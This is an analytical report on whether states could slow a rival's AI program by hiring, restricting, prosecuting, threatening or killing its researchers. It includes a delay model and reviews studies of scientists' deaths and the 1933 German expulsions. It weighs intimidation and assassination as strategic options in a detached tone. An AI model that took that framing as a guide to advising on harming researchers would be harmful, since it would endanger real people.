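# Targeting a rival's AI researchers to slow its program

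## What targeting researchers means and how it could slow an AI program

A state trying to slow a rival's technology can target its equipment, money and supplies, or the people who do the work. Governments have targeted scientists since the 1940s, mostly in one another's nuclear weapons programs. In an article carried by Georgia Tech, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark count nearly 100 cases of what they call scientist targeting, which means capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to hold back a state's weapons program. The definition needs to be broader for AI, because a program can also lose researchers to job offers or travel restrictions.

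The potential targets are researchers at frontier labs, the organisations that train AI models at or near the state of the art. Most of these labs are private companies whose staff work on commercial products, whereas nuclear weapons scientists usually work for a state.

A program slows when its effective research labour falls, meaning the research work it gets done, with people counted by contribution rather than headcount. The shortfall lasts until the program has restored the work the lost person did. This replacement time could range from days to years. Competing states tend to care less about a rival's absolute speed than about relative lead, which is how many months of progress one program is ahead of another.

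### What a frontier lab needs, and what its researchers do

Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, lists five inputs to AI progress: computing power (compute), data, algorithms, energy and talent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, names only compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress at the frontier. The two lists are compatible because people contribute mostly through the other inputs: they invent the algorithms, select the data and decide how to use the compute.

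Of these inputs, compute costs the most. The same report put the compute for a frontier training run at about $500 million. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, and takes less compute but a great deal of labour. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments rather than final training runs, so a lab's progress depends heavily on people who can choose good experiments. Researchers call this skill research taste, and it also includes knowing how to interpret the results.

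For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen asked eight researchers how they spent their time. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Forming hypotheses was vital but quick, while coding and debugging took far longer, even for senior researchers. All eight expected AI to speed up research mainly by taking over that engineering work.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, gives an unusually frank account of what the work involves. The company trained a small language model called SmolLM3 on 384 processors for nearly a month. The team had tested every design change at small scale beforehand, but training slowed sharply within hours of the full launch. They blamed the storage system and moved the data, but the slowdowns continued because the software that feeds data to the model was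 also faulty. When they replaced that software with an older version, the model's error began to fluctuate. This reminded them of a shuffling bug they had dealt with a few years earlier, so they knew where to look.

The last and worst fault showed up after a trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), when SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than a smaller predecessor had at the same point, although its training error looked fine. The cause was a single wrong setting in how the software initialised parts of the model on different chips. The team found it within a day of noticing the gap because they had already ruled out nearly everything else. They then restarted the run from the beginning.

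Much of what helped here was tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and nobody has written down well enough for others to use. SmolLM3 is tiny by frontier standards, and frontier labs publish nothing as candid about their own runs. Hugging Face says training instabilities become more common as models grow, which suggests that experience matters more at the frontier. But a frontier lab can also spread that experience across many more people.

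### The methods, from mildest to most severe

The methods differ in how much harm they do and in what happens to the researcher's skill. The attacker can acquire the skill, gaining roughly what the rival loses. It can also prevent either side from using the skill, perhaps only for a time, or destroy it.

Hiring a rival's researchers moves their expertise to the new employer. Any employer with enough money can do this, and companies do it constantly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (2025). Governments recruit too. KEYT reports that China's Qiming program seeks researchers for the country's commercial technology sector and typically asks for a doctorate and work experience abroad. *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*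 proposes a U.S. government office to identify leading researchers in AI and other fields where China seeks dominance. The name refers to Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German technologists to the United States after the Second World War, according to War on the Rocks.

Only governments can impose visa and travel restrictions, and the effect depends on which direction the researcher wants to travel. Refusing entry to a rival's researcher takes no skills away from the rival, and may help it by keeping the researcher at home. Stopping a foreign researcher already in the country from returning home deprives the rival of that person's skills. The host country gains those skills if the researcher can work there, and otherwise they go unused. The rival can also impose exit bans, which forbid people to leave its territory and so make its researchers harder to hire away. China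 already restricts foreign travel by some of its AI researchers.

Legal pressure requires jurisdiction over the researcher or something the researcher needs. Prosecutors can charge researchers with trade-secret theft or export-control violations, governments can impose sanctions, and companies can sue former employees. A researcher who is detained or busy in court does no research while the case lasts. But a researcher who goes home to avoid the risk of prosecution brings their skills back to the rival, which helps the program the state wanted to slow.

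Induced defection is mostly carried out by intelligence services. A defector leaves a state's program to live under a rival state, and usually tells the rival about the work. The rival gains the researcher's skill, as it would by hiring, but also learns about the program's plans and weak points. A defector risks more than a researcher who is hired away, because defectors may never be able to return and their relatives may still be within the old government's reach.

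Threats against researchers can come from a state, a criminal group or an individual. A threat deprives the program of a researcher's skills if the researcher quits or moves to other work, but achieves nothing if the researcher carries on. Threats appeal to attackers because they can reach many people. Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists during the war of June 2025 and threatened a far larger group over social media, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The institute interprets the threats as an effort to deter recruits as well as the people already at work.

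Killing a researcher destroys their skill for good, but it also carries the highest risk of retaliation of any method, and states have seldom chosen it lightly. *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) concludes from past plots that states turn to them in desperation, when they see no military or diplomatic answer to a threat to their existence. One of those plots was an American plan to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist during the Second World War. Soon afterward, the United States began recruiting German scientists through Operation Paperclip. This served it much better, as the recruits went on to play a leading part in its rocket and space programs.

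### The case for targeting

If a few researchers account for most of an AI program's progress, removing them could slow it substantially. *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0* argues that denying a rival "just a few top minds" can make it less competitive, and Frazier likewise worries about scientists who have few substitutes. The competition to hire AI staff offers some support for this view. Altman described the bidding as a bet that a few algorithmic ideas are still needed to reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) and that a "medium-sized handful of people" can find them.

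Salaries are weak evidence that losing a researcher delays a program, though. A company may pay $100 million because a new hire will help it release a product a few weeks sooner in a very large market, or because the hire will attract others. Neither reason implies that the former employer will be unable to make progress.

Experts also take a long time to develop. A doctorate takes years, and researchers can practice on large training runs only at organizations that conduct them. Hugging Face calls the field a "learning-by-doing" discipline, in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found, based on evidence it acknowledged was limited, that American demand for AI talent was growing faster than the supply of graduates.

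A program that loses a researcher can also lose knowledge in that person's head, such as what the team tried three years ago and why it failed, even if it keeps the code and the chips. Jordan and Whitlark see the same logic in the killings of Iranian scientists, which they describe as aimed at the country's knowledge base and at continuity between generations of experts.

One economic estimate also gives the case for targeting researchers some support, but only a limited amount. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a simple model in which AI research output depends on labour and computing capital. It gives labour an elasticity of 0.8, meaning that a 1 per cent change in labour changes output by about 0.8 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the same change in capital. This estimate is for labour as a whole. If researchers were interchangeable, a program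 that lost 10 of its 1,000 researchers would lose less than 1 per cent of its output, so the case for targeting still depends on those 10 contributing far more than the others.

### The case against

Many people may be able to replace the researchers a program loses. In the interview in which he spoke of a handful of people, Altman also said the real number able to do such work was much larger: "many thousands" whom companies could find, and perhaps hundreds of thousands in the world. He had an interest in saying so, since a competitor was trying to hire his staff, but his claim is consistent with education figures, at least for China. The White House reported that China produces more graduates in AI-relevant subjects than the United States, at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers are growing faster. A large supply of capable junior researchers shortens the time needed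 to replace senior ones, although a new graduate can't replace someone who has run a frontier project. The United States also still produced the larger share of top researchers.

A program that has lost its inventors can also copy other people's inventions. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. In late 2025, Hugging Face thought that two or three people with enough compute could pre-train a model like Llama 3, which had been Meta's best the year before. Copying protects a follower much better than a leader, which has nobody ahead to copy.

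The most serious objection is that computing power, not talent, limits AI progress. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much of 809 language models' scores on a broad knowledge test came from training compute, from progress shared across the field, and from the developer's own techniques. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Developers' own techniques mattered more for smaller models, where some companies got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Epoch AI, reasoning differently, also doubts that clever research can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute.

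These results are good evidence that a lab with excellent people and few chips will fall behind, but weaker evidence about a lab with plenty of chips that loses its people. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, and engineers had to make runs of that size work. Because their skill rose along with compute, a regression of this kind counts the effect of skill as an effect of compute.

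*Burning out*, an essay from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the quality of a team's culture affects the outcome more than the team's separate parts do, and that hiring experienced people from another frontier lab gives only a brief shortcut. If so, recruiting a rival's star researcher would help the attacker and hurt the rival less than expected. But the essay also says that culture is easier to lose than to build, which would make the departure or intimidation of a whole group much more damaging than the same number of scattered losses.

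### Two questions

How much losing a researcher slows an AI program depends partly on whether compute can replace researchers. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that compute and researchers are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but strong complements in a second model that accounts for experiments growing along with frontier models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) judges the evidence inconclusive and suggests settling the question by giving teams randomly varied amounts of labour and compute, though it notes that this would be expensive.

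If researchers and chips are substitutes, a lab can make up for departures by buying more chips. If they are complements, the effect of losing researchers depends on which input is short. A lab with more ideas than it has chips to test them on could lose several researchers and hardly slow down, while each loss would slow a lab with chips to spare. So the first question is whether an AI program depends on few enough people, in work that is scarce enough, for their loss to delay it by months.

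How much losing researchers would slow an AI program may change with research automation, in which AI systems do AI research work that people did before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that can each be done by human researchers or by copies of an AI model running on the lab's compute. The tasks are complements, so progress on some cannot make up for neglect of others. Copies of a model could take over a lost researcher's tasks within days. Or they could take over everything except a few tasks that only a few people can do, which would make the whole program depend on those people. The second question is which of these effects automation will have, and when.

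## A model of the delay caused by losing researchers

The delay from losing researchers depends on how much of the work they did, how long the program takes to replace them, and how far its progress rests on people rather than chips. A short formula puts these together:

rate of progress = K^a × L^(1−a)

*K* stands for the program's computing power and *L* for its effective research labour. Both equal 1 before the loss, so the rate is also 1, which means the program makes one month of progress per month. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of computing power. A 1 per cent rise in *K* raises the rate by about *a* per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in *L* raises it by about (1 − *a*) per cent.

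Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, describes it as the simplest model of output that needs more than one input (Kwa 2026). It treats chips and researchers as something between substitutes and complements. More chips can make up for some missing researchers, but each extra chip adds less than the one before.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical program of 200 researchers, ten supply 30 per cent of L, so each of the ten contributes about eight times as much as an ordinary colleague. Computing power and labour have equal weight (a = 0.5), so the rate is the square root of K × L. When the ten leave, L falls to 0.7 of its original value and the rate falls to √0.7, or about 84 per cent, of its original value.

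Suppose L then recovers evenly over a year. The shortfall is 16 per cent at the start and nothing at the end, and over the whole year it adds up to about 8 per cent of a year's progress, or four weeks. From then on the program moves at its old speed, but four weeks behind where it would have been. A good approximation for modest losses is:

lost progress ≈ ½ × (1 − a) × s × T

Here s is the share of L that the program loses and T is the replacement time.

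If an equal rival hires the ten and makes full use of them, its L rises to 1.3 and its rate to √1.3, or about 114 per cent. If it keeps all ten and could not have found comparable people elsewhere, it gains about seven weeks in the first year. The program also loses four weeks, so the relative lead shifts by about eleven weeks in total, and it keeps shifting by seven weeks a year while the rival's advantage lasts. If the rival would have hired equally good people during that year anyway, the total shift is closer to eight weeks. Hiring the ten therefore improves a state's relative lead two to three times as much as removing them would, provided they work as well in the new lab as in the old one.

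### What changes the answer

Each row below changes one number in the worked case and keeps the others.

| Change | Rate just after the loss | Lost progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 4 weeks |
| Replacement takes three months | 84% | 1 week |
| Replacement takes three years | 84% | 12 weeks |
| The ten supply 5% of L | 97% | 5 days |
| The ten supply 50% of L | 71% | 7 weeks |
| Computing power has a weight of 0.2 | 75% | 6 weeks |
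| Computing power has a weight of 0.75 | 91% | 2 weeks |

The delay is proportional to replacement time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that frontier labs' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If effective labour grew as fast, a lab that had lost 30 per cent of it would regain its old level in four to six months. It would still have lost ground to its rivals, which would have grown in the meantime. A lab can also replace headcount much faster than the judgement of its best people.

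The share of L supplied by the top few researchers matters just as much. Ten average researchers out of 200 supply 5 per cent of L, and losing them delays the program by less than a week. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The same paper recommends that labs publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately, because the available figures cover only total headcount. The best evidence on concentration comes from other sciences, where economists have measured what happened after leading researchers died or were expelled.

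Fear can add to the delay in two ways. If recruits stay away for a while, replacement takes longer, and if it takes two years instead of one, the delay doubles from four weeks to eight. If some stay away for good, L never returns to 1. If it recovers only to 0.9, the program runs at 95 per cent of its old rate and loses nearly three weeks every year for as long as the fear lasts. Within two years, this added delay exceeds the four weeks from the original loss.

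The program can respond by paying more and protecting its staff. Where graduates are plentiful, a great many would have to refuse to join before L fell. An attack may also make the remaining staff more determined. Hiring researchers away probably attracts recruits rather than deterring them, since news of enormous offers makes the field more appealing to students.

### How much computing power counts

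Estimates of *a*, the weight on labour, range from about 0.2 to 1, and none is based on observing a lab that lost researchers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* gave labour a weight of 0.8. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) derives 0.7 from labour's share of research and development spending, which is about 70 per cent in U.S. data covering all kinds of research.

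AI labs divide their spending between computing power and staff in different proportions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a company buys its inputs as cheaply as possible, the weight of each input equals its share of spending. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies. In the first nine months of 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on computing power for research and development and $48 million on staff. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $183 million on such computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on such computing in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs combined.

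These figures put *a* between roughly 0.6 and 0.75, which would shorten the delay in the worked case to two or three weeks. The weight of computing power in research could be higher, because staff spending also covers people who do no research, or lower, because the computing figures include final training runs as well as experiments.

Insiders' guesses fall in a similar range. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that a researcher on Google's Gemini models thought the program might go five times faster with ten times the compute, which implies an a of 0.7. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought better experimental design and choice of projects could get far more out of the same chips. The second point favours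 the view that a few people with excellent research taste matter a great deal.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, describes a hypothetical company with the same compute as a current lab but fewer researchers and less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress must give labour considerable weight. Kwa reports Greenblatt's rough weights as 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The labour weight applies to how fast researchers work, not how many there are. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so losing some of them should slow progress less than 0.55 suggests.

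At one extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Under this assumption, losing researchers would not delay a program.

Better data would help, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software and compute have historically improved together, so studies may credit software with gains that came from more chips.

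The formula also fixes how easily chips and people can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function, higher for substitutes and lower for complements. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimated it at 2.58 in one model and about zero in the other, using only 27 yearly observations of four labs. The paper had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, and it treated all staff as equally able. For comparison, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

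For a loss of this size, the elasticity makes little difference across most of that range. With equal weights, the rate in the worked case falls to about 84 per cent of its original level at an elasticity of 2.58 and to 83 per cent at 0.7. The result changes much only near zero, where the rate falls to 70 per cent if the lab had just enough researchers for its chips, and doesn't fall at all if it had far too few chips to begin with.

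### When one missing skill stops the work

The formula treats researchers as differing only in how much they contribute, so it leaves out the case in which the whole program needs a skill that only one person has. If that person leaves and nobody else can get a training run to work, the run stops, and the delay lasts as long as it takes to restore the skill. A six-week stoppage would delay the program more than losing all ten star researchers in the worked case. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a milder version with complementary tasks, in which neglecting one task slows the work without necessarily stopping it.

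The best-known argument that such skills can disappear is in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if all design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, because nobody would remain to teach new designers. A state that wanted a bomb would still have the old diagrams, but it would have to reinvent much of the craft.

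Their article, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The interviewees said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One counted only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needed to know.

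Countries that tried to copy the American plutonium bomb found it hard. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Soviet scientists a detailed diagram and description of the bomb, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain needed five years, even though British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos helped write a manual from memory. Its explosive castings kept shrinking unevenly, and engineers resorted to filling the gaps with adhesive tape. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and software abroad, but had no finished design by 1991. A shortage of skilled people held it back, although Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981.

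MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these histories overstate the importance of design skill, because every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Many weapons designers also opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasise their own judgement. People without the tacit knowledge could also get surprisingly far. In the Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus describes, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified information, and they succeeded. But they only had to design it, whereas the Soviet and British teams struggled mostly with building one.

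The nuclear case gives limited support to targeting individuals. Weapons designers learned by working beside older colleagues, who also reviewed their proposals, so the group shared the skill and would have kept it after losing any one member. Uninventing nuclear weapons would require the whole group to stop work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and governance.

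### How far the nuclear case applies to AI

Tacit knowledge probably matters less in AI than in nuclear weapons design. Code, experiment logs and papers record much of the work, and anyone with access can copy the code exactly. Two bombs built to the same design can differ, because materials vary from batch to batch and workers fill gaps in the specifications. AI researchers can also run many small experiments, while bomb designers had few nuclear tests to learn from.

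New staff also seem to become useful much sooner. If a lab doubles or triples its staff in a year, at least half to two thirds of them have been there for less than a year. Frontier labs grew at about that rate while improving their models quickly, which they could hardly have done if every recruit had needed five years to contribute. But some recruits brought experience from other labs, so this is better evidence of how quickly people learn a new lab's methods than of how quickly they learn the field.

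Good records don't fully replace experienced researchers. By the 1980s, American bomb designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, refined against decades of test results, but they still relied on experienced colleagues to judge when to trust the output. AI's nearest equivalent to a nuclear test is a frontier training run, which is expensive, happens rarely and can fail in ways that small tests miss. Hugging Face's engineers recognised a shuffling bug during the SmolLM3 run because they remembered a similar one from years before.

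Differences between models from the same company also suggest that labs can't yet reduce their work to a fixed procedure. After allowing for release dates, Mertens and colleagues found that a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Some of that gap comes from models built for special purposes, so the evidence is only suggestive.

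For most jobs, records should keep replacement time short, and AI systems that can read a lab's code and logs may shorten it further. The lab is vulnerable in the jobs that people can learn only on the largest training runs. It can protect itself by making sure that at least two people can do each of these jobs. Losing one person then reduces the lab's labour somewhat, as in the formula, instead of stopping the run.

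## What happened to science when leading researchers died or were expelled

Sudden deaths and political purges sometimes come close to removing scientists at random, so economists study them as natural experiments. A scientist's heart attack, for example, has nothing to do with how well colleagues' research is going. If those colleagues then publish less than similar researchers who lost nobody, the death is probably the cause. These studies provide evidence on two unknowns in the delay formula, the share of the work that leading people do and the replacement time.

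### Sudden deaths in medical research

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. These scientists had 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties, about 47 each. The economists matched nearly all of these coauthors with researchers at the same career stage and with a similar publication rate who had written papers with stars who were still alive. After a star died, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal influence, fell by about 8 per cent. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5 per cent.

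The drop in the coauthors' output became clear only three or four years after the star's death, and their output never recovered. The economists suggest that coauthors take time to use up a star's last ideas, and that many felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant.

Disruption to current projects explains little of this, because the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier. Working at the same institution as the star made no measurable difference, but the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's suffered a further drop of 11 to 12 per cent. Losing a heavily cited star also seemed to do more damage, while losing a heavily funded one did not. The economists conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or connections.

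Oettl studied the coauthors of 149 scientists who died, and measured how helpful each scientist had been by how often other researchers thanked them in papers. After the most helpful scientists died, their coauthors published as much as before, but the quality of the work fell. A group may therefore depend heavily on someone whose own publications are unremarkable.

*Superstar Extinction* followed only people who had worked with the star, so it could not show whether anyone else took up the star's research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole topics instead. It studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, about half of them after a long illness. It used text-matching software to find papers on the narrow topics they had worked on, and compared 3,076 topics that had lost a star with 31,142 topics on which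 similar stars were still working.

After star scientists died, their collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers on these topics, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers beforehand, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The newcomers came from other fields and mostly built on work other than the star's. Their work was unusually influential, and the number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by 38 per cent. While the star was alive, outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the star. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Fewer outsiders arrived where the star's collaborators were close-knit or influenced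 funding and publication.

The study has two main weaknesses. Published papers are an imperfect measure of progress, and a topic can attract more papers while losing the line of research that would have produced useful results soonest. The study also counted coauthors as collaborators only if they held posts at American medical schools or grants from the National Institutes of Health, so it treated some coauthors in industry or abroad as outsiders.

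### Inventors in companies

Companies can reassign staff and hire replacements in ways a scientific field cannot, so studies of patent inventors better match the situation of a frontier lab.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and compared the two inventors' past collaborators. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' collaborators earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 per cent lower.

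Other inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the dead colleague lost nothing and even patented slightly more, perhaps because promotions and resources became available. People who had worked with the co-inventors but never with the deceased showed no clear effect.

Most of the loss came from joint projects that could no longer happen. The co-inventors' patent count fell by about 9 per cent, but only by about 3 per cent when Jaravel and colleagues excluded patents shared with the deceased. Losses were largest when the collaboration had been long, recent and intensive. The economists attribute this to team-specific capital, meaning what people learn about working with one another and cannot use with anyone else. The loss was also substantial when the deceased had earned as much as the survivor or more, while losing a junior co-inventor had no clear effect.

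The tax records did not include the cause of death, and some of these inventors had probably been ill for a while. But the results were similar when the economists excluded people with high medical expenses.

Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022), in *Filling the Gap*, made a similar comparison in Germany, using 845 unexpected inventor deaths between 1980 and 2014. Surviving co-inventors produced about 2 per cent fewer patents over the next five years than the co-inventors of matched living inventors. The decline occurred entirely among co-inventors who worked for a different employer from the deceased, and who produced about 5 per cent fewer patents. Those with the same employer showed no decline, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way.

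Survivors at the same employer were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. The study argues that the employer needs to fill the gap quickly and the remaining collaborators are the easiest replacements, so they can bargain for better conditions and more resources. The promotions came before any change in productivity, which fits this explanation. But the study inferred the extra resources from careers and patents, without seeing the companies' budgets.

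This is encouraging for a lab that loses someone, but it leaves out part of the loss. Poege and colleagues measured the survivors' patents, which excludes whatever the dead inventor would have produced alone. A company can also fall a year behind on one project while its remaining staff patent at their usual rate, especially if it moves people over from other work.

Losing a whole team may be worse. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Bankruptcy, Team-specific Human Capital, and Innovation* that the quality of American inventors' patents fell after their employers went bankrupt, and fell further if the bankruptcy broke up their teams. A bankruptcy shows the effect of losing colleagues less clearly than a sudden death does, because the company may have been short of money and losing good people long before it failed. But the result agrees with the finding that colleagues become more valuable to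 each other as they work together.

### The expulsions from German universities

The largest natural experiment began in 1933, when the Nazi government passed a law removing "non-Aryans" and political opponents from public posts. Anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent counted as "non-Aryan". According to Onozuka (2012), a Japanese review of research on the dismissals, German universities dismissed 13 to 18 per cent of their researchers within two years, including several Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half their staff while others at the same university lost nobody, which lets economists compare them. Most of the dismissed researchers soon emigrated, and almost all their collaboration with former colleagues in Germany stopped.

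Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, traced the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. The published version, from 2012, found no evidence that those who kept their posts suffered when they lost brilliant colleagues in their departments. However, Jaravel and colleagues cite Waldinger's estimates that losing one coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's output by 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry.

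Doctoral students depended much more on the people around them than professors did. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of a department's professors strongly affected its students' later success but had no effect on other professors' productivity. Established professors had networks outside the university that students had yet to build. Losing good professors could therefore harm a department's students without making its remaining professors less productive.

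*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares departments that lost scientists with departments that lost buildings to bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

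The four-to-one ratio matches the weights of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for capital in one of the estimates for AI, but this is probably a coincidence. A physics or chemistry department in the 1930s could do important work with modest equipment, and its theorists needed hardly any, whereas a frontier lab that lost its chips could not train a model. A country can also rebuild a bombed laboratory from ordinary materials, but a state cut off from advanced chips may be unable to replace them at any price.

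German departments also had unusual difficulty finding replacements, because the government had excluded many of the best candidates from every university at once and few foreign scientists wanted to move to Nazi Germany. Waldinger compares departments within the same country, which removes most of the general effects of dictatorship and war. But the comparison cannot show how quickly a department would have recovered if it could have hired anyone.

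Other countries gained from the expulsions. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared American patenting in the émigré chemists' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in the United States, so the economists repeated the comparison using the dismissed chemists' earlier specialities and still found a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from new researchers entering these fields, with little change in the productivity of inventors already there.

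This suggests that a state that attracts a rival's experts can gain more than their own work, because they draw other people into their field. But new entrants need time to train, and the American gains built up over years, so such gains would matter less in a contest that lasted only a few years.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from their measuring different groups of people. A star's collaborators do worse in nearly every study because they lose ideas and joint projects. Most colleagues who only shared a building or an employer with the star carry on as before, since they didn't rely on the star in the same way.

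The decades-long decline of German departments is harder to explain if the professors who stayed were as productive as ever. The simplest explanation is that the departments no longer had the work of the people they lost. If a department replaces an outstanding physicist with an average one, its total output falls permanently, even if nobody else slows down. Weaker professors also train weaker students and probably find it harder to attract good colleagues.

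The medical topics recovered because researchers anywhere in the world could take them up. The star's papers were still available, other universities were intact, and a newcomer needed only a grant and an interest in the subject. The topics also lost one leader at a time. A German department, by contrast, had to persuade specific people to come to its own university, and it sometimes had to replace half its staff while other departments were also hiring.

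A field can recover even if the institution that lost its leaders does not. Physics did well after 1933, but much of the best work had moved to Britain and the United States. A state's success in slowing a rival therefore depends on where the replacements work. If the replacements join another lab in the rival's country, the state has delayed one company but may have hardly slowed the country's program.

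### What carries over to an AI lab

None of these studies covers a frontier AI lab, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that work differently from medical research. Most life scientists belong to small, fairly independent groups. A large training run is closer to particle physics, which they cite as an example of work that only a few very large teams can do.

The German company results are probably the best guide to what happens when a lab loses one researcher. A frontier lab can promote a close colleague the same day, give that person more chips and raise the pay of anyone thinking of leaving, and it has strong incentives to do so. These steps won't replace what two people had learned about working together, but they should prevent much of the wider damage.

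Secrecy makes it harder for an AI lab to recover from losing a researcher, because nobody outside can pick up a project the lab has never published. When a medical researcher died, outsiders could read their papers and continue or replace the work. An AI lab has to find a successor among its own staff, or hire one and bring them up to date. A large lab has plenty of researchers on other teams who can already read the code, though, and it can still use anything that competitors and universities publish.

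A lab's most senior people may also hold back alternatives to their own ideas, as the medical stars seem to have done without meaning to. If so, a departure could free computing power for an approach the lab had neglected. That approach might be better or worse than the original plan, so an attacker could not count on a delay.

In the worked case from the previous section, ten researchers supplied 30 per cent of a lab's effective labour, and losing them delayed it by about four weeks. Indirect losses could lengthen that delay. Suppose each of the ten had 47 collaborators among the remaining 190 staff, and each collaborator lost 5 to 8 per cent of their output for every departing researcher they had worked with. If those losses simply added up and the collaborators recovered within the same year, the delay would grow to about six weeks. If the lab did as well as the German employers, the delay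 would stay near four weeks.

Even six weeks may be too high an estimate for the short term, because the medical coauthors' losses took three or four years to become clear. Part of that lag came from the grant cycle, and AI labs reassign computing power much faster than funding agencies award grants, so both the damage and the repair should come sooner. But the lag may also have come partly from coauthors slowly using up a star's last ideas. If so, an AI lab could also keep using a researcher's ideas for some time after the researcher had gone.

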